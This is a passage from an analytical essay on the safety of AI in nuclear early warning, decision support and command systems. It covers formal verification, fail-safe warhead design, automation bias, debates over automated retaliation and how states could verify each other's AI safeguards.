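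Many real images get no guarantee this large. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 49 per cent of images against changes of up to 0.5. By 2022 other researchers had raised that share to 71 per cent.

A larger radius isn't always better. A distant missile's exhaust may fill only a few pixels, so a classifier that ignored every change of that size would also ignore the missile. The noise added by smoothing could also hide faint signals. Engineers who smooth a warning model may therefore get fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

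A more basic limitation is that smoothing guarantees only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. Suppose a model receives accurate images of a conventional strike on a radar station and reports the start of a nuclear war. That report could still receive a strong certificate, because slightly different pixels would produce the same report. The model has misinterpreted the missiles, and the distance between two images does not measure that kind of error.

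### Formal verification and "guaranteed safe" AI

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or model satisfies a stated property. It has worked well for some ordinary software. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that the core of an operating system, called seL4 and about 8,700 lines long, does what its specification says. In a later test, DARPA gave hackers access to a non-critical part of an unmanned helicopter's computer, which ran on seL4, and they could not reach the flight controls from there. Engineers could use the same methods in NC3 to verify a program that authenticates orders, or one that separates the nuclear network from other networks.

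Neural networks are harder to verify, but verifying small ones is feasible. In 2017 Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks with 300 artificial neurons each, designed to stop drones from colliding with other aircraft. For instance, they proved that a network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They also found inputs for which a different property failed. Newer tools can verify properties of some networks with millions of parameters, but large language models have billions or more.

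Specifying what to prove is harder. "Near" and "from the left" are ranges of numbers that the drone's network receives as inputs, but nobody can write down the set of satellite images, radar tracks and intelligence reports that mean a nuclear attack has begun. That is largely why engineers would need machine learning to recognise one.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio, Russell and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof to much more capable systems. An AI system would come with a mathematical model of how its actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability of harm. Other people could check the proof without understanding the AI. Supporters of this approach consider ordinary testing inadequate for high-stakes systems, for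 much the same reason as Littlewood and Strigini did.

The proof would apply only to the model of the world it uses. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such models can at best roughly approximate the physical world over short periods, so strong guarantees about real effects are not possible. A proof also needs accurate facts about the starting conditions, which are hard to collect even for a single building.

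This objection is especially serious for nuclear advice. A model of the world would have to include how a rival's leaders interpret an alert, how they respond to a threat and whether they believe a hotline message. Governments have argued about such questions for decades. If the engineers assumed that the rival backs down under pressure, the verifier might produce a valid proof that a threatening option is safe, even though that option could start a war if the assumption is wrong.

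Supporters can reply that a rough model of a rival is useful if its assumptions are cautious. Engineers can allow for a wide range of behaviour by the rival, compare the model's predictions with events as they happen, and stop relying on the AI when the predictions no longer match. This approach would suit a nuclear power station, where operators can shut down the reactor while they find out what is wrong. It would work in a nuclear crisis only if the people in charge could switch off the AI and carry on safely without it.

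## Fail-safe design in warheads, and in AI for warning and advice

American engineers have made nuclear warheads fail safely even in accidents that nobody predicted, by arranging the components so that damage leaves the warhead unable to explode. To do the same for AI, engineers must first decide what a safe failure would be. That is fairly easy for software that handles launch orders but very hard for software that warns or advises.

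### How a warhead fails safe

In the early 1950s, crews kept a bomb's nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon and inserted it shortly before use, sometimes in flight. Until they inserted it, a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. As fear of a surprise attack grew, this procedure became too slow. Designers sealed the material inside and relied on switches to keep electricity away from the detonators.

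Many of these switches turned on when they received 28 volts from the aircraft, which a loose wire could also supply in a crash. Analysts calculated the danger with fault trees, but Plummer and Greenwood explain in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* that some of the assumptions were badly wrong, including that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit. A safety group at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the electrical parts of US warheads, tested components in fires and other accident conditions and found that circuit boards melted and made new connections. According to Weaver, the group filled a "burned board room" with ruined parts to convince visiting officials. An event tree for AI could also rest on false assumptions, and its results would then be wrong even if the arithmetic was correct.

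The group's new design encloses the detonators and firing components in a metal barrier that keeps out stray electricity, even lightning. Some energy has to get in when the president orders an attack, so the barrier has a rugged mechanical switch called a strong link. The switch completes the firing circuit only after it receives a particular sequence of pulses, called the unique signal.

The sequence typically has 24 pulses, each of type A or type B. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares it to a maze with no way back. Each correct pulse moves the mechanism forward one step, and one wrong pulse locks it in the safe position. Purely random pulses would produce the correct sequence about once in 17 million (2^24) attempts.

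Damaged equipment isn't random, however. A shorted wire might send A far more often than B, and nobody can know in advance which way the wiring of a burning aircraft will lean. The Sandia engineers therefore chose sequences that turn such tendencies against the accident. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that a sequence has twelve As and twelve Bs, and that the damaged wiring sends A with probability q each time. The chance of producing the whole sequence is

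q^12 × (1 − q)^12

which is highest when q is one half, the random case. If A is twice as likely as B, the chance falls to about one in 69 million. An irregular order also defeats a source that simply alternates.

A modern warhead has two strong links, each with its own sequence. The first sequence shows that a person intends to use the weapon. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its nuclear handbook, states that a human must enter this sequence and that the weapon cannot store it. The second often comes from sensors that detect a deliberate delivery, such as a missile's climb out of the atmosphere and return to it.

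A hot enough fire will destroy even a strong link, so the weapon also has a weak link, a deliberately fragile part that it needs in order to explode. The weak link is often the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators. It contains a material with a low melting point, so in a fuel fire it fails permanently before the strong link gives way. The two parts should sit close together, but in the first generation they sometimes didn't, and Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that a local hot spot could have defeated the strong link while the capacitor still worked.

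The design works because a disabled warhead is harmless, so engineers know what state every failure should lead to. It also relies on passive physics, since the capacitor melts even without power or human monitoring. The strong link also responds to so few inputs that engineers can analyse them all.

The always/never conflict applies here too. In the late 1950s the Army resisted an extra switch on its missile warheads because the switch might make them less reliable. Strong and weak links also do not protect against a mistaken order, because a crew following that order enters the correct signal.

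### What a safe failure would mean for AI

Software that helps to carry out a launch has a harmless state, no launch, so engineers know how it should fail. If a component breaks, the order should stop there, though crews would then need another way to send a genuine one. Weaver suggests building more fail-safe features of this kind into command and control, as long as they don't hamper legitimate messages.

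Early-warning systems have no equivalent safe way to fail. If a model that monitors satellite data stops working, an attack could go undetected. An enemy would have a reason to disable the model if officers took an outage to mean that no attack was under way, but if they took it as a sign of attack, a software fault could push the country towards war.

The danger of a warning system going silent depends partly on the weapons it is meant to protect. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that nobody can judge AI in command and control apart from a country's forces and doctrine. His example is the American silo-based missiles. A country without them would feel less pressure to launch on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous. The same reasoning applies to a missed attack. If enough weapons would survive, officers can respond to a broken sensor by waiting,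 which is then nearly harmless. Changing the forces may therefore reduce the danger from a warning model's errors more than changing the model would.

A crash is the least serious failure in decision support and seems harmless, since staff can return to their maps and printed plans. A summary that leaves out the one report contradicting other signs of an attack is more serious because it can look exactly like a good summary, whereas a jammed strong link in a warhead gives no such false impression.

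AI in warning and advice also lacks the other two advantages. A warhead can include a part that melts at a known temperature and disables the weapon before it can detonate by accident, but a neural network has no comparable part that would disable it before it could mislead someone. A strong link distinguishes between two kinds of pulse, whereas a language model accepts any text.

### Keeping AI out of the launch path

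The simplest safeguard is to give AI no part in creating or authenticating an order. Mueller and colleagues worked out strict rules for ordinary computers between the operator and the warhead. A computer may pass on the 24 pulses of the unique signal only one at a time, must treat every pulse alike, and may not store the sequence. If it packed all the pulses into one message, a single error could make it retrieve and send that message. Under these rules, the computer never has the whole sequence to send, so nobody has to prove what it would do in a fire.

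A government could adopt a similar rule that no AI model be able to read, store or assemble the codes that authenticate an order. Compliance would be much easier to check than a promise that a model would never misuse the codes. The rule would probably permit the route-finding AI that Major General Neuman wants, if the AI forwards encrypted orders it cannot read.

Mueller and colleagues warned warhead designers not to depend on circuits or algorithms that try to detect and block a wrongly sent signal, because the accident that sends the signal may also disable the detector. Giving an AI model access and adding a second program to catch unauthorised orders would rely on the same kind of safeguard. Such a program could still be useful as an extra layer on top of the physical separation.

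Keeping AI out of the launch path cannot prevent a genuine order based on false information. In the earlier example, a model misclassifies a conventional strike as nuclear without ever handling the launch codes.

One-way data links can help enforce the separation. A typical one, often called a data diode, is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. Engineers could send copies of the sensor data through the link to an AI model, whose results would appear on a separate screen. Even if the model failed, it could not alter the original data.

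This safeguard also relies on passive physics, and it works very well for what it covers. But false data can travel in the permitted direction, as the training data did in 1979. The model also needs updates, and people who carry them across on portable drives can carry malicious software too. The Stuxnet worm is thought to have reached computers at an Iranian uranium plant this way, even though they had no internet connection. Officers will also have two screens to read, and if the model's screen is clearer and faster than the one showing raw data, they may stop looking at the raw data.

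### Independent sensors and older systems

Two independent sensors make a false alarm far less likely to be believed, as the calculation in an earlier section showed. This protection depends on where the independent information enters the system. Lin argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data in November 1979 would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic training tape supplies all the signals that a real attack would. Discovering the error required looking outside that data, as the officers did. A model with its own direct connection to the sensors might have detected the discrepancy, but one that received the data after the tape had entered could not have.

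Future warning systems may have less of the protection that comes from checking satellites against ground radars. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, explain that ground radars detect manoeuvring hypersonic missiles later in flight than ballistic ones. One answer is to track them from space alone, with different types of satellite sensor. Each type could still serve as a check on the other, but two satellites would share more weaknesses than a satellite and a radar do, such as reliance on the same communication links or the same program for interpreting heat.

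Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, recommends checking AI against independent sources and using several models trained on different data. Using several models is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because language models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. It would be stronger if one of the models were replaced by a short program with fixed rules.

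Higgins also wants warning systems that still work without AI. Lin calls this separability and makes it one of his conditions for lower-risk use. It is probably the closest early warning can get to a fail-safe state, because officers can go back to the way they worked before if the model fails.

The fallback has to exist when operators need it. Unused equipment loses its funding and spare parts, and people lose their skills, a problem that CNA, an American research organisation, lists among the risks of AI in nuclear operations. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that automation takes over routine work, so people get less practice but still have to handle the situations it can't manage. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots lost control, and the aircraft hit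 the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard.

A warning centre could reduce this danger by working without its AI on randomly chosen days. It would also have to decide in advance when staff should stop using the AI, because a model that is confidently wrong gives them no signal to stop, whereas a crash forces them to.

### Models that abstain

Engineers can also let a model decline to answer. The computer scientist C. K. Chow published a standard rule for this in 1970. Suppose a false alarm costs F, a missed attack costs M, and an answer of "don't know" costs c, while p is the probability that an attack is real. Reporting an attack has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and reporting none has an expected cost of pM. The model should abstain when c is smaller than both, that is, when

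c/M < p < 1 − c/F

If F and M are both 1,000 and c is 1, the model should abstain whenever p is between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent. This is sensible in peacetime, when an officer has time to investigate and abstaining does little harm. During an apparent attack, each minute spent investigating uses up the president's time, so c rises. Once c reaches 500, the range disappears and the model must always answer. Under this rule, the model therefore abstains least when time is shortest, which is also when an error would do the most damage.

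It also assumes that the model's estimate of p is accurate. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) tested several ways of estimating a model's confidence and found that all generally became less reliable as the inputs moved further from the training data. A model could therefore report high confidence in an unfamiliar crisis, when it should abstain.

Abstention is more useful when the task is narrow and the answer can come from another source. An image classifier that cannot determine whether a vehicle is a missile launcher can pass the picture to an analyst, who may have plenty of time to examine it.

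### Extra time

Supporters of AI in early warning often argue that it would give leaders more time to decide. Hruby and Miller estimate that leaders currently have about 15 minutes to decide how to respond to an attack by land-based missiles. They think more time would be stabilising for countries that might launch before the missiles land, but note that faster warning isn't necessarily the best way to gain it.

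Part of the gain could come from sending an alert sooner. For example, if analysts had already seen preparations at a launch site, a warning could go out after the first satellite detection, before other sensors confirmed it. Leaders would have the most time possible, but they would begin their discussion without knowing whether the attack was real. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes how leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and had time to discard them. A president who has spent five minutes choosing targets may find it hard to accept that radar has detected no missiles.

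AI that found mobile missiles before launch would give the United States more notice of an attack, but Hruby and Miller warn that countries with small arsenals might then adopt launch on warning themselves, for fear of losing their weapons before they could use them. Their leaders would have less time to decide whether a warning was real, and a false alarm could start a war.

A government that wanted to keep the extra minutes could adopt a rule that no alert goes to the president until a second sensor has reported, even if the model has finished its assessment earlier. The rule would be hard to maintain in a country that fears losing its silo-based missiles while it waits.

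### How well people check machines

Most official commitments rely on a person to catch errors that other safeguards miss. The United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, arrange this differently. In the United States, according to Hruby and Miller, analysts at NORAD confirm a satellite detection before leaders hear of it. In Russia, an automatic warning goes to the leadership, while a duty officer reports through a separate channel and can argue that the alert is an error. Russian leaders may therefore have already seen the warning by the time the officer disputes it.

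Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, has been studied for decades, mostly outside the armed forces. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and all had instruments that were always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

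In the event tree described earlier, operators missed one false alert in 100. If they missed 65 in 100 instead, the risk of an accidental launch would rise from one in ten million per year to about one in 150,000. Students playing a flying game are a poor guide to how trained officers would perform, so this calculation only indicates how much the risk depends on the assumed miss rate.

Professionals make the same kind of mistake. Mosier and colleagues reported in 1998 that when airline pilots in a simulator received a false automated warning of an engine fire, nearly all shut the engine down. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. In a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), a supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The most experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82 per cent of the time when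 the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

Adding a second person may help less than the military's two-person rule would suggest. That rule requires two qualified people, each able to detect an incorrect act, whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that pairs of students using an automated aid were just as likely as students working alone to miss events the aid had missed and to follow its wrong advice. Training about automation bias made students less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss events the aid had missed. So a warning crew might learn to challenge an alarm and still overlook an attack that its model failed to detect.

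People can also trust a machine too little. In a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked participants to identify aircraft with help from either a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Senior leaders have little time to learn about AI, so they may well be in the group that relies on it too much.

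Even a perfectly calibrated leader needs other evidence to check an AI's advice against. Lin imagines a system in which AI processes the sensor data and gives a confident recommendation to the national leader, who has no other information. The leader is in the loop but has no basis for disagreeing. The sensible remedy is to preserve a separate route for evidence, such as an officer who examines the raw data and records a judgement before seeing the model's conclusion. This takes time, and some military leaders prioritise speed. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command responsible for defending North America, told Congress that he favoured a human "on the loop" for missile detection, to benefit from the speed of machines.

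### When a safeguard causes the accident

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that using many safeguards to cover one another's gaps can backfire, because each backup makes a system more complicated and can fail in ways its designers did not expect.

One of his cases is the B-52 that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 with four hydrogen bombs aboard. Thule had a radar for detecting Soviet missiles, and Strategic Air Command kept a bomber circling nearby as a redundant safeguard against a false alarm. If contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or a cable had failed. But if the bomber had crashed into the radar and one of its bombs had exploded, NORAD would have lost both the radar and the bomber and detected a nuclear explosion, so the safeguard itself would have produced what looked like evidence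 of an attack. The false alarm of June 1980 had a similar origin, because the faulty chip corrupted messages that were sent only to show that the line was working.

In a later paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan described three ways redundancy can backfire. The first is common-cause failure, which includes one backup damaging the rest. The second is shirking, in which people check less carefully because they expect someone else to do it. The third is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected. All three could apply to AI. A program meant to cross-check the sensors could corrupt the data that everyone sees. Officers might become less vigilant because they rely on the model to catch problems. A government impressed by its new warning system might rely more heavily on launch on warning, cancelling the safety that the system had added.

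Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who studied what they called high-reliability organisations, were more optimistic about redundancy. They observed aircraft carriers and air-traffic control, where complicated and dangerous work rarely goes badly wrong. On a carrier, several people watch each landing and talk constantly, and even junior sailors can stop an operation that looks unsafe. Redundancy there consists of people who actively look for errors, which makes shirking less likely. La Porte later objected that Sagan had exaggerated the group's optimism, since they had never claimed that these organisations could not fail.

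The nuclear record supports both sides. No weapon has exploded by accident, and crews caught every known false alarm. They also had practice, since the Senate report on the alarms of 1979 and 1980 counted 147 in eighteen months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. But unlike the crew of an aircraft carrier, which lands aircraft every day and soon learns of its mistakes, a warning crew has never seen the attack it is waiting for. An AI that filtered out most of the false alarms would also take away most of the crew's practice in recognising them.

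Sagan's argument is a good reason to prefer safeguards that remove something, such as access to launch codes, over safeguards that add another layer of software. It doesn't show that two sensors are worse than one. CNA warns more specifically that several AI systems operating together may interact in complex and unpredictable ways. Testing the systems one at a time would not reveal these interactions.

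### The case for automated retaliation

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, see almost the opposite danger. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), they argue that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles are shortening the time between detection and impact, perhaps so much that a president could be killed before assessing an attack and issuing an order. An enemy who believed this might be tempted to strike. Lowther and McGiffin proposed an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses decided in advance and direct the forces. They argue that the system would make an attack less likely by making retaliation certain, and that the president would still make the decision, but before any attack began.

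The proposal responds to a real weakness, since a deterrent that nobody can order into action deters much less. But if the illustrative warning system described earlier were connected to automatic launch, its false alarms would start a nuclear war about once every 27 years. Requiring two fully independent sensors to agree would lengthen the interval to about 270,000 years, but if the second sensor repeated just 1 per cent of the first one's errors, the interval would drop to about 2,700 years.

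The United States has other ways to make sure that someone can retaliate. Its missile submarines at sea are very hard to find, airborne command posts can transmit orders, and the law provides successors to the president. Fixing weaknesses in these arrangements would probably be safer than removing the person who might notice an error. Hruby and Miller, who favour several uses of AI in NC3, call automated retaliation highly risky and want governments to avoid it.

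Russia's Perimeter, often cited as the precedent, is by most accounts more cautious than Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system and rejected it. In the version that entered service in the mid-1980s, senior commanders had to activate the system during a crisis. If both conditions described earlier then arose (nuclear explosions and lost contact), the officers in the bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the surviving missiles and broadcast firing orders to them.

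Perimeter thus waits for explosions, whereas a system that has to act before incoming missiles land must trust its warning sensors. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made war less likely because a leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. The argument is serious, because a fail-deadly backup can make delay less dangerous and so give early warning something like the harmless state it otherwise lacks.

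The danger returns once the system is active, because loss of contact pushes a few isolated officers towards launching, and communications could fail for many reasons in a crisis. One nuclear explosion, whether from an accident or a limited strike, might be enough to meet the other condition. Replacing the officers with AI would remove the last people able to ask whether the whole country had really been attacked.

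The countries most tempted by such systems may be the least able to make them safe. Some motives for automating have little to do with how well the technology works. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that the more a state fears losing its ability to strike back, the riskier the automation it will accept. It adds a political motive, which is that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its forces so that a few trusted people could control them.

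### Pause, restrict or carry on

Other writers think that fears about AI and nuclear weapons are overstated. According to a commentary in AI Frontiers, political leaders, especially authoritarian ones, guard their most important powers and do not want to hand them to a machine. Armed forces want AI for finding and striking thousands of moving targets, while nuclear weapons are mostly meant for large targets that planners chose long ago. In a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none concerned nuclear decisions. The real dangers, on this account, are arms racing, miscalculation, and new weapons that leave people less time.

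This is persuasive about delegation, although the Chinese armed forces would be unlikely to publish their most sensitive requests. It is less reassuring about advice. The commentary argues that leaders won't blindly follow a machine against their own judgement, but a bad summary or a false warning shapes that judgement before the two can conflict. Its section on miscalculation mentions hallucinations, biased data and deepfakes that have already misled heads of state. If such errors can lead people into a conventional war, they can presumably reach nuclear decision-makers too.

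A moratorium would keep machine learning out of early warning and decision support until someone can show it is safe there. The reasons for it are the lack of real attack data, the limits of testing and the weakness of human checking. Waiting also keeps the choice open, because a government that installs AI and lets its older systems and skills decay may be unable to go back. A state can also pause on its own, without inspecting its rivals. Hruby and Miller support a similar ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems until the technology is "better understood and proven".

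Depp and Scharre (2024), however, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that AI, if properly implemented, could reduce nuclear risk through better warning and more resilient retaliatory forces. Waiting also carries risk, because the present system isn't fully safe. A total moratorium would forbid even uses that carry little danger, such as a program that only looks for failing sensors. If it lasted until someone proved a failure rate of one in ten million per year, it might never end. A pause limited to models that merge warning data or recommend nuclear options would avoid most of these objections.

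Hruby and Miller mainly recommend research. They think AI will inevitably enter nuclear weapon systems, so they want the United States to give priority to approaches with low technical risk and to fail-safe protocols for high-consequence uses. They also want it to publish the results where security allows and to encourage other nuclear-armed states to do similar work. Hruby had directed Sandia, where the strong link began as this kind of research. It is encouraging that the safety group took only about two years to formulate the new approach, but half the stockpile still lacked the improvements two decades later. For AI, the research would have to cover the whole arrangement of sensors, displays, crews and forces, because a warning model has no safe output of its own.

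Lin lists six conditions that make an application less risky, which can help decide which uses can go ahead in the meantime. He advises policymakers to consider them together without combining them into one score. The table applies the conditions to three uses. Lin regards predictive maintenance as a safer testing ground and recommendations for action as a riskier use. The other judgements in the table follow from the evidence above.

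| Lin's condition | Predicting maintenance | Merging warning data | Advising in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Usually | No | No |
| Companies are pursuing something similar | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Hardly any | Sometimes |
| Users can compare the output with a clear right answer | Yes | For known launches, not for attacks | No |
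| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes | If crews keep the older method in use | If staff keep practising |
| An independent mechanism can limit the damage | Yes | If the raw data stay separate | Only if advisers have other sources |

The conditions classify the easy cases well. They also identify a less familiar candidate, AI that helps to control access to nuclear weapons, which Lin discusses separately. It could flag worrying changes in the records of people with access so that a human can review them, or recognise people by their walk. Keeping the door shut and calling a guard is a safe response to a doubtful result, provided that a wrongly excluded crew can still get in quickly when it must.

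Counting how many of the six conditions a use meets isn't enough, as the harder cases show. An AI crisis adviser might meet three of them by resembling a commercial product, allowing an hour for review and being easy to switch off, but it could still persuade a president to use nuclear weapons on false grounds. For uses with consequences this serious, the last condition should be compulsory, and the model should not be used unless someone can name an independent mechanism that would stop its worst error.

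## Whether one state can prove its safeguards to another

A government that has kept AI away from its launch orders, or has tested a warning model thoroughly, can't expect a rival to take its word for it. Letting the rival check would bring foreign inspectors close to some of the government's secrets, and how close depends on what the government wants to prove.

The most modest claim a state could try to prove is that there is no AI in its launch path, the equipment that creates, authenticates and carries an order. A more ambitious claim is that a particular model passed a particular test. The most ambitious is that the accident risk of the whole system is below a threshold, such as the one in ten million per year that Saltini and Pan propose.

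| Claim | Evidence a rival would need | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| No AI lies in the launch path | The wiring, hardware and software of the devices that handle orders | Inspectors would see how orders travel |
| A given model passed a given test | Fair scenarios, an honest result, and proof that the same model is in service | Anyone with access can replace software |
| The whole system's accident risk is below a number | How often sensors, models, crews and leaders fail, separately and together | Nobody has these figures |

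Inspectors can check a cable by looking at it, and it will usually still be there the next day. To check a model, they have to test how it behaves and then find out whether the state actually uses the model they tested. No inspection can give a rival more confidence about the risk of the whole system than the state's own engineers have.

A claim that the launch path contains no AI is easier to prove than a test result only if it covers a known set of equipment. A promise that a country has no AI anywhere in its nuclear forces would be harder to prove than a test result, because inspectors would have to establish that no hidden computer was running AI.

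### Lin's case against verification

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues that agreements to limit AI in nuclear command and control would be "fundamentally unverifiable", even with highly intrusive inspections. Earlier treaties limited things that satellites could see, such as missile silos, submarines under construction and missile tests, but AI developers work indoors. Letting inspectors in would not help much, because they can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code running on it, and a determined adversary could easily disguise the code's purpose. Lin advises states to rely instead on restraint in their own use of AI, which is the purpose of his conditions for lower-risk uses.

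Software is also easy to change after the inspectors leave, so even an honest inspection shows only what a computer was running that day. A technician can replace a model in minutes, whereas a country that had destroyed its missiles under a treaty would need factories, test flights and probably years to replace them, and its rival would have a good chance of noticing.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are similarly pessimistic about present methods but want researchers to develop better ones. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could identify banned missiles by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and experts from either side could check the result. Nobody has an equivalent test to show whether an AI model will recommend a catastrophic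 escalation. They also note that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, so the political conditions for inspections are poor too.

Lin's argument is strongest for the agreements he mainly has in mind, which would stop countries from using AI to find and destroy each other's nuclear forces, because that software could run on almost any computer. The argument is weaker for the launch path, where an inspector doesn't need to understand a program if the computer running it has no connection to the equipment that sends orders. Lin's argument is also about high-confidence verification, and a rival might still find weaker evidence useful.

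### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

Nuclear inspectors have often had to check objects they were not allowed to see fully. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes two ways they did this. Under New START, the host country opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their exact shape. At three missile assembly plants, teams of 30 American or Soviet monitors lived nearby and checked large objects as they left, without ever entering the plants. States have accepted extensive inspection. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors over 700 nuclear facilities.

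Confirming that an object is a warhead is harder than counting covered warheads. A state that had promised to dismantle 100 warheads could hand over 100 dummies. A detailed radiation measurement would expose them, but the same measurement of a real warhead would reveal its design. One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement and shows only a conclusion, such as a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the device, but the inspectors may suspect that the host has rigged it to show green, and the host may suspect that it secretly stores the data.

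In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that never records the secret. They based it on zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The test compares a suspect object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A grid of detectors counts the neutrons that pass through each object. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total.

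Suppose the total is 1,000. The host preloads 800 where the warhead lets 200 neutrons through, and 400 where it lets 600 through. The inspectors then see 1,000 at every point. *ZKPs* (2020) compares this to laying a photograph over its own negative, which leaves an even grey. A dummy that let 350 neutrons through at the first point would produce 1,150 there, and the inspectors would know it was a fake.

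The host could try to cheat by preloading 650 at that point to match the dummy. To prevent this, the host has to supply two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose which set goes behind the template and which behind the suspect object. A set prepared for the dummy has an even chance of ending up behind the template, where it would show 850. A cheating host would pass one such test half the time, but would pass ten in a row only one time in 1,024. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that confirmed key parts of the method.

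*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that any test of this type depends on a genuine template. If the template were a dummy, other dummies would match it perfectly. Inspectors could reduce this risk by picking the template at random from missiles on duty, since a country is unlikely to rely on dummies to deter an attack. AI raises a similar problem, because a rival needs to know that the model inspectors test is the one in use.

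### What carries over to AI

Baker studied the nuclear record to see whether inspectors could verify agreements on AI. He is cautiously optimistic that, with certain preparations, the difficulties he foresees would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing the data on them. Governments would also need to set up a limited inspection system early and strengthen it later, as they did with nuclear inspections. The IAEA at first concentrated on facilities that states had declared and missed a secret Iraqi weapons programme, part of which occupied buildings next to the declared ones. After the programme came to light in 1991, dozens of states agreed to much wider inspections.

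Baker's optimism applies only to training that uses thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. A model that recognises missile launches might need only a few chips to train and one to run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) has the same scope and acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Baker and Lin therefore disagree less than they seem to. Inspectors might one day verify how a country trains its largest models and still know very little about its early-warning software.

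Baker and colleagues break verification into four questions. Does the state describe its declared uses of AI accurately? Do those uses follow the rules? Is it using the declared computers for anything else? Does it have hidden computers? A state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to catch it, so verification is roughly as strong as its weakest part. In NC3, that would be the search for undeclared uses and hidden computers.

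They also recommend interviews and whistleblower protection, partly because neither needs new technology. But an officer who told Moscow about the software in an American command post would be committing a serious crime, so in practice a rival would depend on its spies.

The technical methods are developing slowly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as usable now. It also cites an earlier judgement that audits thorough enough to detect active deception are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that states can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. That is less helpful in NC3, where states are very reluctant to give access.

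### Committing to a model and testing it

Suppose the United States wants to show Russia that one of its warning models rarely mistakes a harmless event for an attack. It could use the following protocol, in which the inspectors learn the result without seeing the design, as in the warhead test.

American engineers put the model's parameters, code and settings into one file and compute the file's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a public formula derives from the file. Changing a single parameter gives a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash. Publishing the hash commits the United States to that exact model. To switch models later without detection, it would need two models with the same hash. If the hash is 256 bits long, finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts, a number with 39 digits.

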